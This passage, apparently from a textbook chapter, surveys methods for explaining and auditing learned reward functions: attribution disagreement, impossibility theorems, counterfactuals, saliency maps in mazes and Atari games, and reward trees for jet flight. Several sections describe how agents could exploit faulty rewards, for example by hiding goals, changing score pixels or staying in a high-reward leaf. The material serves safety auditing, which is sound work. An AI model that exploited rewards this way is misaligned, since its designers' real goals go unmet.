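Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how common such conflicts are among local explanations of classifiers. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare raw importance values across methods. The data scientists cared about the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

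Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top $k$ features in each list. The table shows their values for the delivery robot, with $k=2$.

| Measure | What it counts | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that are in both lists | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists at the same position | 0 |
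| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | Undefined, as Gini importance has no sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | Undefined, as above |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features | $-0.2$ |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that are in the same order | 0.5 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of measure, so "well correlated" needs a definition before the test. The number of features also matters. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants with seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not have fallen below 0.6 even for unrelated explanations.

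Krishna and colleagues tested six local methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for a news article classifier, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, a much simpler model. This is discouraging for using these methods on large reward models, although the study did not test any.

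The methods that did agree tended to be similar in design. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It consistently disagreed with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both fit a weighted linear model to altered copies of the input, and both used the same image segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement between two methods may therefore reflect their shared design more than it reflects the model.

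Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. People chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 percent of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Intuition is a poor way to choose between explanations when the aim is to find an unsuspected fault. Most people would expect a delivery robot's reward to depend on the address, so they would choose the ranking that puts scanner errors last.

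Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. The paper's headline figure of 86 percent, for responses that described either an arbitrary rule or no answer, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

### What an attribution cannot settle

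Replacing LIME with a method that has stronger mathematical guarantees might seem to be a way out. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two popular guarantees do not help with questions of this sort. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features at an input $x$ add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over a baseline, a reference set of inputs $\mu$:

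$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = \hat R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,\hat R(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the same number it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

A reward with one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. If the baseline is $x=0$ and the input is $x=1$, completeness requires the attribution to equal $\hat R(1)-\hat R(0)$. One possible reward is $x$. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls with a slope of $-1$, reaching 1 at $x=1$. Both get an attribution of 1, so a designer who sees only the attribution cannot tell them apart, even though increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the first reward and lowers the second.

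The theorem extends this to many features and to any two hypotheses about how the output changes as one feature moves within a fixed distance of its current value. Consider any rule for choosing between the hypotheses from the attributions alone. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, of correctly keeping that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, of correctly rejecting the first. Then

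$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the model meets the bound exactly, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing. The theorem requires the baseline to include some values outside the neighbourhood. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

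The theorem concerns a guarantee that covers every model in the class, so it doesn't settle whether attributions also fail on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

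The theorem does not cover Russell and Santos's check, because LIME's weights need not be complete and Gini importance does not describe a single input. But it would apply if a designer replaced LIME with SHAP, and the local ranking could then become less reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether one feature matters within a distance $\delta$, a designer can draw $n$ random values in that range and see whether any of them changes the output. If the output never changes faster than a rate $L$, a bump of height $\varepsilon$ is about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide at its base, so each draw has at least a $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ chance of landing on it. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects the bump with probability

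$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five draws are enough for a 92 percent chance. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. It also grows with $L$, so a reward with a sudden jump could still be missed.

The direct approach is easy for the delivery robot. The designers take any recorded state, switch the scanner error on, and see the reward rise by 6. This one extra evaluation answers the question that the two rankings left open, but somebody has to think of the edit, as with the covered lens.

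### Local and global counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations also come in local and global forms, and the relation between those forms is much clearer. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) consider classifiers whose features each take a limited number of values. They derive five types of counterfactual, two global and three local, from nine desirable properties, or axioms. To apply their definitions to the delivery robot, we can call a score high if it is at least 6 and low otherwise. A score is then high if the scanner shows an error, or if the parcel is undamaged and at the right address.

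A global necessary reason for a class is a set of feature values that every member of the class has, so losing any of them guarantees a different class. Among the 16 possible combinations of features, those with low scores share only one value, a working scanner. It is odd for every bad delivery to have a working scanner, and noticing this would lead the designers to the fault. Unlike Gini importance, this definition treats every combination equally, however rarely it occurs in the recorded data.

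A global sufficient reason consists of values that rule out a class wherever they occur. For low scores, one such reason is "right address and undamaged". A damaged, late parcel at the right address, with the scanner working, scores 4. It would score 6 if it were undamaged, so "undamaged" is a local reason. It is the weakest kind, which Amgoud and Cooper call credulous, because an undamaged parcel at the wrong address would still get a low score. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce credulous reasons.

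They also prove that every credulous reason can be obtained by taking some global sufficient reason and removing the values the input already has. Here, removing "right address" from the global reason leaves "undamaged". The two explanations are consistent, but a designer comparing them feature by feature would find the address in only one and might count that as a disagreement.

Some differences between local and global explanations are unavoidable. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always provide a non-empty explanation that is the same for every input in a class and mentions only values the input has. A perfect delivery with a working scanner scores 7, and a late, damaged parcel at the wrong address with a scanner error scores 6. Both scores are high, but the two states share no feature values, so no non-empty explanation can be true of both.

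Applying this theory to a reward requires a cutoff between high and low scores, and the results can depend heavily on it. If a high score meant at least 7 instead of 6, the late, damaged, misdelivered parcel with a scanner error would count as low. Low scores would then have no feature value in common, and the global necessary reason that exposed the fault would disappear. Listing every combination also gets harder with more features. Four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations, but 40 have about a trillion, and designers who checked only the combinations in their recorded data could again miss the rare ones.

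## Saliency maps and edited inputs in a gridworld and Atari games

One edited input exposed the delivery robot's fault, but only because the designers thought to switch the scanner error on. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues tried saliency maps and edited inputs on trained networks without knowing what faults they would find. Brown, Goo and colleagues had already put occlusion maps of learned Atari rewards in an appendix to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), although Michaud and colleagues believed that nobody had applied neural network interpretability methods to reward functions before. Brown, Goo and colleagues did not test what their maps suggested.

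Michaud and colleagues trained their networks by regression on the true reward, using transitions recorded while an expert policy played. For small mazes they used the plain gradient, because each pixel is a separate feature. For Atari games they blurred patches of the screen, because an object such as a ball covers many neighbouring pixels. They also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values, but these worked poorly in their setting.

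### A reward for hiding the goal

The maze was an 11-by-11 greyscale image containing an agent and a goal block. At the start of each episode, the goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The network received two images, the state $s$ before a move and the state $s'$ after it.

The environment's own rule uses both images, finding the goal in $s$ and checking whether the agent covers that square in $s'$. But the gradient was far larger for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$, so the network was probably computing something else. The second image is enough to get the right answer on the training data, because an agent standing on the goal hides it. Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise.

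They tested the guess with three transitions that could not occur in the original maze.

| Edited transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal in the maze | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | 0 | Large and negative |

The third result only partly fits the guess, which predicts 0. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network gives negative reward for visible goals rather than positive reward for their absence. The training images never showed more than one goal, so they did not determine how the network would respond to several.

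The saliency map is a local explanation, but it suggested a global rule, which the edits then tested. Three edits can't establish a rule for every possible image, but these three were well chosen because the true rule and the guessed rule give different rewards for all of them. On ordinary transitions the learned reward closely matched the true one, so more test data from the same maze would not have distinguished the two rules.

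Michaud and colleagues then built a maze that always had goals in both corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal and 0 elsewhere, but the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Yet policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

This is probably because reaching a goal still hid one of the two, and a reward of 0 is better than a negative one. Suppose the reward away from the goals was $-0.1$. Adding 0.1 everywhere gives 0.1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, which is one tenth of the true reward. If every episode lasts equally long, this shift and scaling don't change the best policy. If episodes end at the goal, the penalty for each step elsewhere still gives the agent a reason to reach it quickly.

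This reward would fail in some mazes. Michaud and colleagues imagined an object that removes every goal when the agent reaches it. In a maze with two goals, an agent standing on one would earn about 0 per step, because the other stays visible. An agent that used the object to remove both would earn about 1 per step from then on, or roughly 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.99, even though its true return would be 0.

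Michaud and colleagues did not train an agent in such a maze, but this is still a prediction of exploitation made from an explanation, before any training. The prediction came mostly from the rule, because anyone who knows that the network penalises visible goals can ask what else might make goals disappear. The saliency map alone would not have prompted that question, since the goal's pixels should matter to a correct reward too.

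### The score display in Seaquest

In the Atari experiments, the network received the game's four latest frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. The true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, blurring the ball changed the learned reward most. That is sensible, because the ball's distance from the bricks shows whether the player is about to score. But in Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most consistently.

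The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score, which few people would have thought to list among the things a learned reward might depend on. Seaquest updates the score in the same frame that brings the reward, so the network can compare the newest frame with the one before and output 1 when the score pixels change, without being able to read the digits. Breakout updates the score one step after the reward, so the display has not yet changed when the network has to output 1, and the ball is a much better clue.

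Michaud and colleagues checked the maps by running the same networks on frames with the score removed. The Breakout network still output 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. These results confirmed the maps in both games.

Whether the Seaquest reward is faulty depends on where it will be used. In the ordinary game, the displayed score goes up only when the player scores, so the reward is accurate, and an agent could exploit it only by finding another way to change the score's pixels. Michaud and colleagues were more worried about research practice, because a method for learning rewards can pass an Atari test by detecting a changed number if the score is on the screen. They recommended removing the score from such tests.

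Brown and colleagues had already masked the score and the number of lives in all eight of their games, along with other status displays such as Seaquest's oxygen meter. Their maps for Seaquest highlighted the submarine and nearby enemies instead. But they trained on ranked demonstrations rather than by regression, so the masking may not be the only reason for the difference.

### What the returns can show

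Michaud and colleagues also trained policies on both kinds of reward, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each policy trained for 10 million steps. The table gives the true return each policy reached, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
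|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Michaud and colleagues pointed out that a policy trained on the Seaquest reward, in the last row, still did better than random play even though the reward had lost its main feature and become noisy.

Removing the score also lowered the return of policies trained on the true reward, by 28 percent in Breakout and 47 percent in Seaquest, even though the true reward does not depend on the display. A fall in return therefore does not by itself show that removing the score damaged the learned reward.

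The drops for the learned rewards are also the opposite of what one would expect from the maps. The Seaquest policy lost 24 percent, while the Breakout policy lost 37 percent even though removing the score had not affected its reward. This difference could easily be chance, since the table gives one number for each setting and no measure of variation between runs.

The table also does not show why the learned rewards did so much worse than the true ones when the score was on screen. The learned rewards may have been wrong in states that the expert never visited, or PPO may have struggled to learn from them. Agents had no way to change the score display without scoring, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would exploit the display.

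Michaud and colleagues concluded that saliency maps and edited inputs can predict when a reward's output will change, but not whether the change will affect the policy. They called the methods conservative, meaning they flag major differences along with many irrelevant ones. The clearest example is the maze with two goals, where nearly every output was wrong but the policy was fine. But conservative methods can still miss things, and Michaud and colleagues warned that theirs could give engineers a false sense of security.

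They suggested EPIC as a starting point for better tools. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences in shaping and scale, but it needs the true reward for comparison.

### Simplifying the reward before viewing it

Adam Gleave, one of the three authors, returned to the problem with Erik Jenner in 2022. Before plotting a learned reward, Jenner and Gleave look for its simplest equivalent by solving

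$$R^* = \arg\min_{R' \sim \hat R} J(R'),$$

where $R' \sim \hat R$ means that the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, and the cost $J$ measures how hard a reward is to read. In larger environments the potential is a small neural network, which gradient descent adjusts until the cost stops falling. The search only needs to be able to evaluate $\hat R$, so it works however the reward was learned.

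No single cost captures readability, so Jenner and Gleave used two:

$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\,f\bigl(R'_t\bigr), \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\,f\bigl(R'_t - R'_{t+1}\bigr),$$

where $R'_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$. The first favours rewards that are close to 0 on most transitions, so that a reader has only a few to look at. The second favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow the trend. They recommended showing the reader the best reward under each cost.

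A short corridor illustrates the effect of the sparsity cost. The agent starts up to three squares from the goal and earns 1 for reaching it, which ends the episode, with a discount of 0.9. The middle column below adds shaping, with the negative distance to the goal as the potential. The last column uses potentials of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at one, two and three squares from the goal.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped by distance | Another equivalent reward |
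|---|---|---|---|
| Three squares away to two | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Two squares away to one | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| One square away to the goal | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One square away to two | 0 | $-0.8$ | $-0.19$ |
| Two squares away to three | 0 | $-0.7$ | $-0.17$ |
| Average size | 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.07 |

The average size in the bottom row is the sparsity cost with $f(x)=|x|$. It is lower for the original reward than for the version shaped by distance, as it should be. But it is lowest for the last column, where the reward penalises retreating from the goal instead of rewarding arrival. The best policy is the same for all three rewards. So the simplest reward by this measure isn't always the one the designers wrote, and a reader could misunderstand that simplest reward.

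This did not cause trouble in Jenner and Gleave's ten-by-ten grid, where the search left a plain goal reward largely unchanged. The search also removed a random potential, which had made the plotted reward particularly confusing. In a second version of the grid, the original reward encouraged the agent to follow a diagonal path. The search also recovered something close to this reward, even though a reward along a whole path isn't sparse.

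The learned rewards came from two methods applied to the same grids, preference comparisons generated from the true reward and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. With preference comparisons, the goal was usually a little easier to see after the search, but the plots were still hard to read. The rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

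The search worked better on mountain car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. There are too many transitions to plot them all, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time as an expert drove. They trained one reward on preferences that followed the true reward and another on preferences that also favoured progress towards the goal, as people's judgements often do. The search made both easier to read, especially the second, but some noise remained. When they ran the search on shaped versions of the true reward, it returned clean curves, so they attributed the remaining noise to real errors in the learned reward.

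That is useful because it separates harmless complexity from mistakes. It also addresses the false alarm in the two-goal maze, at least if episodes don't end at the goal. With a discount of 0.99, a constant potential of $-10$ adds 0.1 to the reward at every step, the kind of shift that made those outputs look wrong. Jenner and Gleave did not try their method on that maze.

The method removes only shaping, although other changes to the reward are also harmless when the environment is fixed. Its two objectives suit plots of reward values. For saliency maps, Jenner and Gleave suggested looking for a reward with sparse gradients instead, but they did not test this. They also judged readability from their own plots rather than by asking people what they understood. A simpler reward still has to be shown on some set of transitions, and the mountain car plots covered only an expert's driving, so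 they would not have shown a fault that an expert never triggers.

### Whether a saliency map depends on the network

Some saliency maps may also reveal little about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps look the same, they cannot explain anything the network learned.

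On image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model.

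In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs kept, fell to about zero almost immediately. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken a map of a largely random network for a real explanation.

Michaud and colleagues cited these tests in support of using the plain gradient, but passing them is only a minimum requirement, and the results depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on specially designed tasks, including some where each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, so the results gave no reason to prefer either method.

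More recent evidence is less reassuring. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, was 0.92 on photographs with a similar watermark split but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

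If saliency maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly for that first group. Clark and colleagues found that it stood out for all three groups, including the networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether a test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 percent.

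The score in Seaquest is also a bright, sharp-edged shape laid over a picture, which could cast doubt on its saliency map. However, the five methods Clark and colleagues tested included integrated gradients but not the plain gradient or blurring. Blurring measures an actual change in the output, so it cannot highlight pixels that have no effect on the network. Breakout also has a score display, and it did not stand out there. The strongest evidence that the score matters is that the Seaquest reward became noisy without it, because this result doesn't depend on a saliency map.

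### Testing the stories people tell about maps

Even if a map is faithful to the network, people can read too much into it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 saliency-based claims about game-playing agents. Forty of them proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

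Atrey, Clary and Jensen then tested three explanations that they had formed by watching saliency maps. They used a version of the Atari games that let them edit the game itself, for example by moving a brick, rather than only altering pixels. Blurring pixels can produce screens that would never occur in the game, and the network's response to such a screen may not mean much.

The best-known explanation concerns Breakout, where a player can dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball above them. A trained agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If so, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. The brightness seemed to depend heavily on the tunnel's position, not just its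 presence.

Their next test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals and replaced it with random numbers. The edits hurt the agent's play to different degrees, so the score mattered, as the map suggested. But the score's brightness followed a similar pattern under every edit. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the map was little help in predicting which edits would do the most harm.

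Enemies in Amidar had seemed to grow brighter in the saliency maps as they came closer to the player. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness was close to zero for all five, so the apparent pattern was not real.

All three explanations failed, although three examples from two games can't show how often such claims fail. The experiments also concerned policies, and a claim about a reward function is usually easier to check because the reward is a single number for a single transition. One edit can show whether the reward depends on the score, whereas a claim that an agent is aiming at something involves its behaviour over many steps. Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to explore and experiments to explain, and Michaud and colleagues used both in roughly this way.

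Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still hold this view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability research. They judge that such methods help with triage, debugging and initial auditing, but are not enough when someone needs to know how a network computes its answer. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes saliency maps of agents as mainly exploratory so far, and tries to make them more systematic by tracking how an agent's attention changes during training.

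A saliency map can look sensible even when the learned reward is faulty, as happened with the reward Brown and colleagues learned for Pong, a simple tennis game. The map highlighted mainly the ball, with some weight on the paddles, but the reward favoured long games that neither side won or lost by much. The ball matters both for winning points and for keeping the rally going, so the map looks reasonable whichever the reward encourages. Brown and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing learned and true returns over many games, which requires the true reward. The policy lost by only 2 points on average, compared with 6 in the best demonstration, so its results alone might not have raised suspicion.

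Such doubts are hard to settle when nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, have started to build a test bed where the answer is known. They rewrote the Atari 2600 console as a program that gradients can pass through, and matched every pixel of a standard emulator on 64 games. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero. This is because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and a tiny change to the joystick signal does not change that number.

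A saliency map based on that gradient would wrongly show the joystick as having no effect. When Maier and colleagues let the position vary smoothly, the whole gradient fell on the cannon, as it should. They have so far applied this method only to the console, not to any policy or reward network trained on its games.

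## A reward learned as a decision tree for flying an aircraft

A reward function that is itself a decision tree is another case in which the correct explanation is known. Between 2021 and 2023, Tom Bewley and co-authors at the University of Bristol and the aerospace company Thales learned such trees from preferences.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced the method on four small simulated tasks. Bewley and colleagues then revised it for handling a fast jet. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) motivate the method by noting that pilots recognise good flying but can't always say why it is good. A tree is a compromise between a weighted sum of features, which is easy to read but cannot express a hard limit such as a minimum safe altitude,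 and a neural network, which can express the limit but is very hard to read.

### From preferences to a tree

The simulator describes each step of a flight with 78 numbers, which cover the action and the states before and after it. With advice from aerospace engineers, Bewley and colleagues condensed these into 30 features, such as altitude, roll angle and the distance to another jet. An evaluator then compares flights in pairs and picks the better one.

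Ideally, a program would adjust every test and every leaf's reward together until the tree predicted the evaluator's choices. That search is too large for an ordinary tree, so Bewley and colleagues split the problem into four steps. (A differentiable tree can learn everything at once by gradient descent, as in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), which a later section covers.)

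The first step ignores what happens within a flight and estimates a single number for the whole of it, the return $g_i$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of recorded preferences, and $(i,j)$ means that the evaluator preferred flight $j$ to flight $i$, the estimates minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{L}} -\log\frac{1}{1+\exp(g_i-g_j)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with one free number per flight in place of a network. The zero point is arbitrary, so Bewley and colleagues shifted the estimates until they all had the same sign. The choice of sign matters when a flight can end early. In their landing task, an episode usually ends because the jet has reached the runway, so they made every reward negative. With positive rewards, the agent could have collected more reward by delaying the landing.

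The second step shares out these returns among the leaves of a tree. Let $T_i$ be the number of steps in flight $i$, and $n_{il}$ the number of those steps that fall in leaf $l$. The reward for the leaf is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

Suppose three flights of 20 steps have estimated returns of 40, 20 and 10, or 2, 1 and 0.5 per step. If they spend 4, 2 and 3 steps in a leaf, the leaf's reward is $(8+2+1.5)/9 \approx 1.28$.

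The method gives every step of a flight an equal share of the credit, whether or not the step helped. This worked better than the alternatives, though it seems crude. Bewley and Lecue tried a least-squares fit that could assign credit more freely, but it gave extreme rewards to regions that only a very good or very bad flight had visited, sometimes for a single step.

Averaging also prevents any leaf from being worth more per step than the best recorded flight was on average. If all flights have the same length, no new flight can therefore earn a higher learned return than the highest estimate among the recorded ones. Averaging could not produce a bonus as large as the cleaning robot's for a covered lens. However, a bad flight can still stay in a high-reward leaf and earn nearly as much as the best one.

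The third step grows the tree. Starting from a single leaf, the program tries every feature and every threshold halfway between neighbouring recorded values. For each candidate it recalculates the leaf rewards and counts the preferences that the tree gets wrong,

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1} = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{L}} \mathbf{1}[\,G_j \le G_i\,],$$

where $G_i$ is the sum of the leaf rewards along flight $i$. It keeps the split with the lowest count and repeats until no split helps or the tree has 100 leaves.

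Bewley and Lecue had instead used the standard variance rule, which gives little weight to a condition that seldom occurs, such as the cleaning robot's covered lens. Counting preferences gives a rare condition more influence if it decides many comparisons, but the condition still has to occur in at least one of the compared flights.

In the last step, the program prunes the tree by removing one test at a time, always the one whose removal does the least harm, until only the root remains. It then picks the tree from this series with the lowest sum of $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ and a small penalty per leaf.

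All four steps run again after every flight. The evaluator compares the new flight with about five earlier ones, the program grows a new tree from scratch, and the agent flies again to maximise the new reward. The agent plans its actions using five neural networks, trained beforehand on 100,000 random steps, that predict how the jets will move. At each step it searches for the best ten-step sequence of actions and takes only the first. A more common type of agent, which learns without a model of the jet, needed about 50,000 flights instead of 200 to do as well.

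### Three flying tasks

In the task called Follow, the agent has to turn and fly in formation with another jet on a straight path. In Chase, it has to stay at or above a safe altitude while pursuing a jet that moves erratically. In Land, it approaches a runway.

The evaluator was a program rather than a pilot. Bewley and colleagues wrote a true reward for each task, and the program always picked the flight with the higher true return. For Chase, the true reward was

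$$R = -\bigl(|d-20| + 10\,\theta + 5\,|\rho| + 100\cdot\mathbf{1}[h<50]\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $\theta$ the angle between the agent's nose and that jet, $\rho$ the roll angle and $h$ the altitude. Follow had a plain weighted sum of three features, and Land had 15 terms. Each run used 1,000 preferences over 200 flights. Bewley and colleagues repeated every run ten times and did the same with a neural network in place of the tree.

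They scored each learned reward by its regret ratio,

$$\text{regret ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

All three terms are returns measured with the true reward. $G_{\text{true}}$ is the return of an agent that plans with the true reward, $G_{\text{learned}}$ of one that plans with the learned reward, and $G_{\text{random}}$ of one that acts at random. The ratio is 0 if planning with the learned reward does as well as planning with the true one, and 1 if it does only as well as acting at random. If the true reward led to a return of $-200$ and random actions to $-1{,}200$, a ratio of 0.12 would mean that the learned reward led to a return of $-320$.

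The table gives the median over ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Tree split on preferences | Tree split on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

A negative ratio means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided the agent better along the way, as reward shaping can.

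*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) gives lost performance as a reason to explain rewards after they are learned rather than learn readable ones. Here the loss was mostly modest. The preference-split tree performed worse than the network by 0.036 on Land, 0.070 on Chase and 0.120 on Follow. Follow has the simplest true reward, but that reward is linear, and a tree can only approximate a slope in steps. Bewley and colleagues think the gap may narrow as the true reward gets less linear, but they say three tasks are too few to settle it.

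On Follow and Land, the trees predicted more of the recorded preferences correctly than the networks did, but the agents that used the trees flew worse. So a designer can't choose between two rewards just by checking which one fits the preferences better.

The 2023 paper also tested both kinds of reward on poorer data. Neither performed much worse with a quarter of the preferences or a quarter of the flights. Both coped with an evaluator that made mistakes in up to about 20 percent of comparisons, and the gap between them usually narrowed as the data got poorer. This is encouraging for work with real pilots, although their mistakes, unlike the random errors in these tests, probably follow patterns.

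### Auditing the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues analysed the best of the ten trees for Chase in detail. It has 17 leaves and a regret ratio of $-0.011$. They could compare the tree with the true reward, which a real auditor would not be able to do.

The tree uses all four features of the true reward, mostly in sensible ways, such as rewarding agents for keeping the other jet in front. It also tests altitude at exactly 50 and gives a low reward below that. Agents using this tree broke the altitude limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree that was split on variance did not capture the limit precisely, and its low-flying agents often failed to catch up with the other jet.

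The tree has no test for the ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance in any test is 43.3, so its distance tests treat all closer positions alike. The true reward subtracts 23.3 per step at a distance of 43.3 and 20 per step at a distance of 0, where the two jets would collide. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few of the preferences depended on this difference, and that choosing the compared pairs more carefully might have helped. The omission did little damage in this run, but a pilot could find it without knowing the true reward, by noticing that none of the distance tests would penalise getting too close.

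The tree also contains features that the true reward does not use, such as closing speed. Here the mistake may be harmless or even helpful, because a jet that is falling behind will soon be too far away. The next section discusses the general problem, which researchers call causal confusion.

Leaf 13 contains only one of the 4,000 recorded steps. That step comes from flight 77, the eighth best of the 200, so the leaf gets that flight's high average reward. Yet the jet was more than 73 away from its target at the time, and nothing about the step seems to merit the reward. If an agent could return to leaf 13 and stay there, it would earn about as much reward as a good flight while doing the task badly. There is no report of an agent doing this. An auditor can find such leaves mechanically by searching for high rewards based on very few steps.

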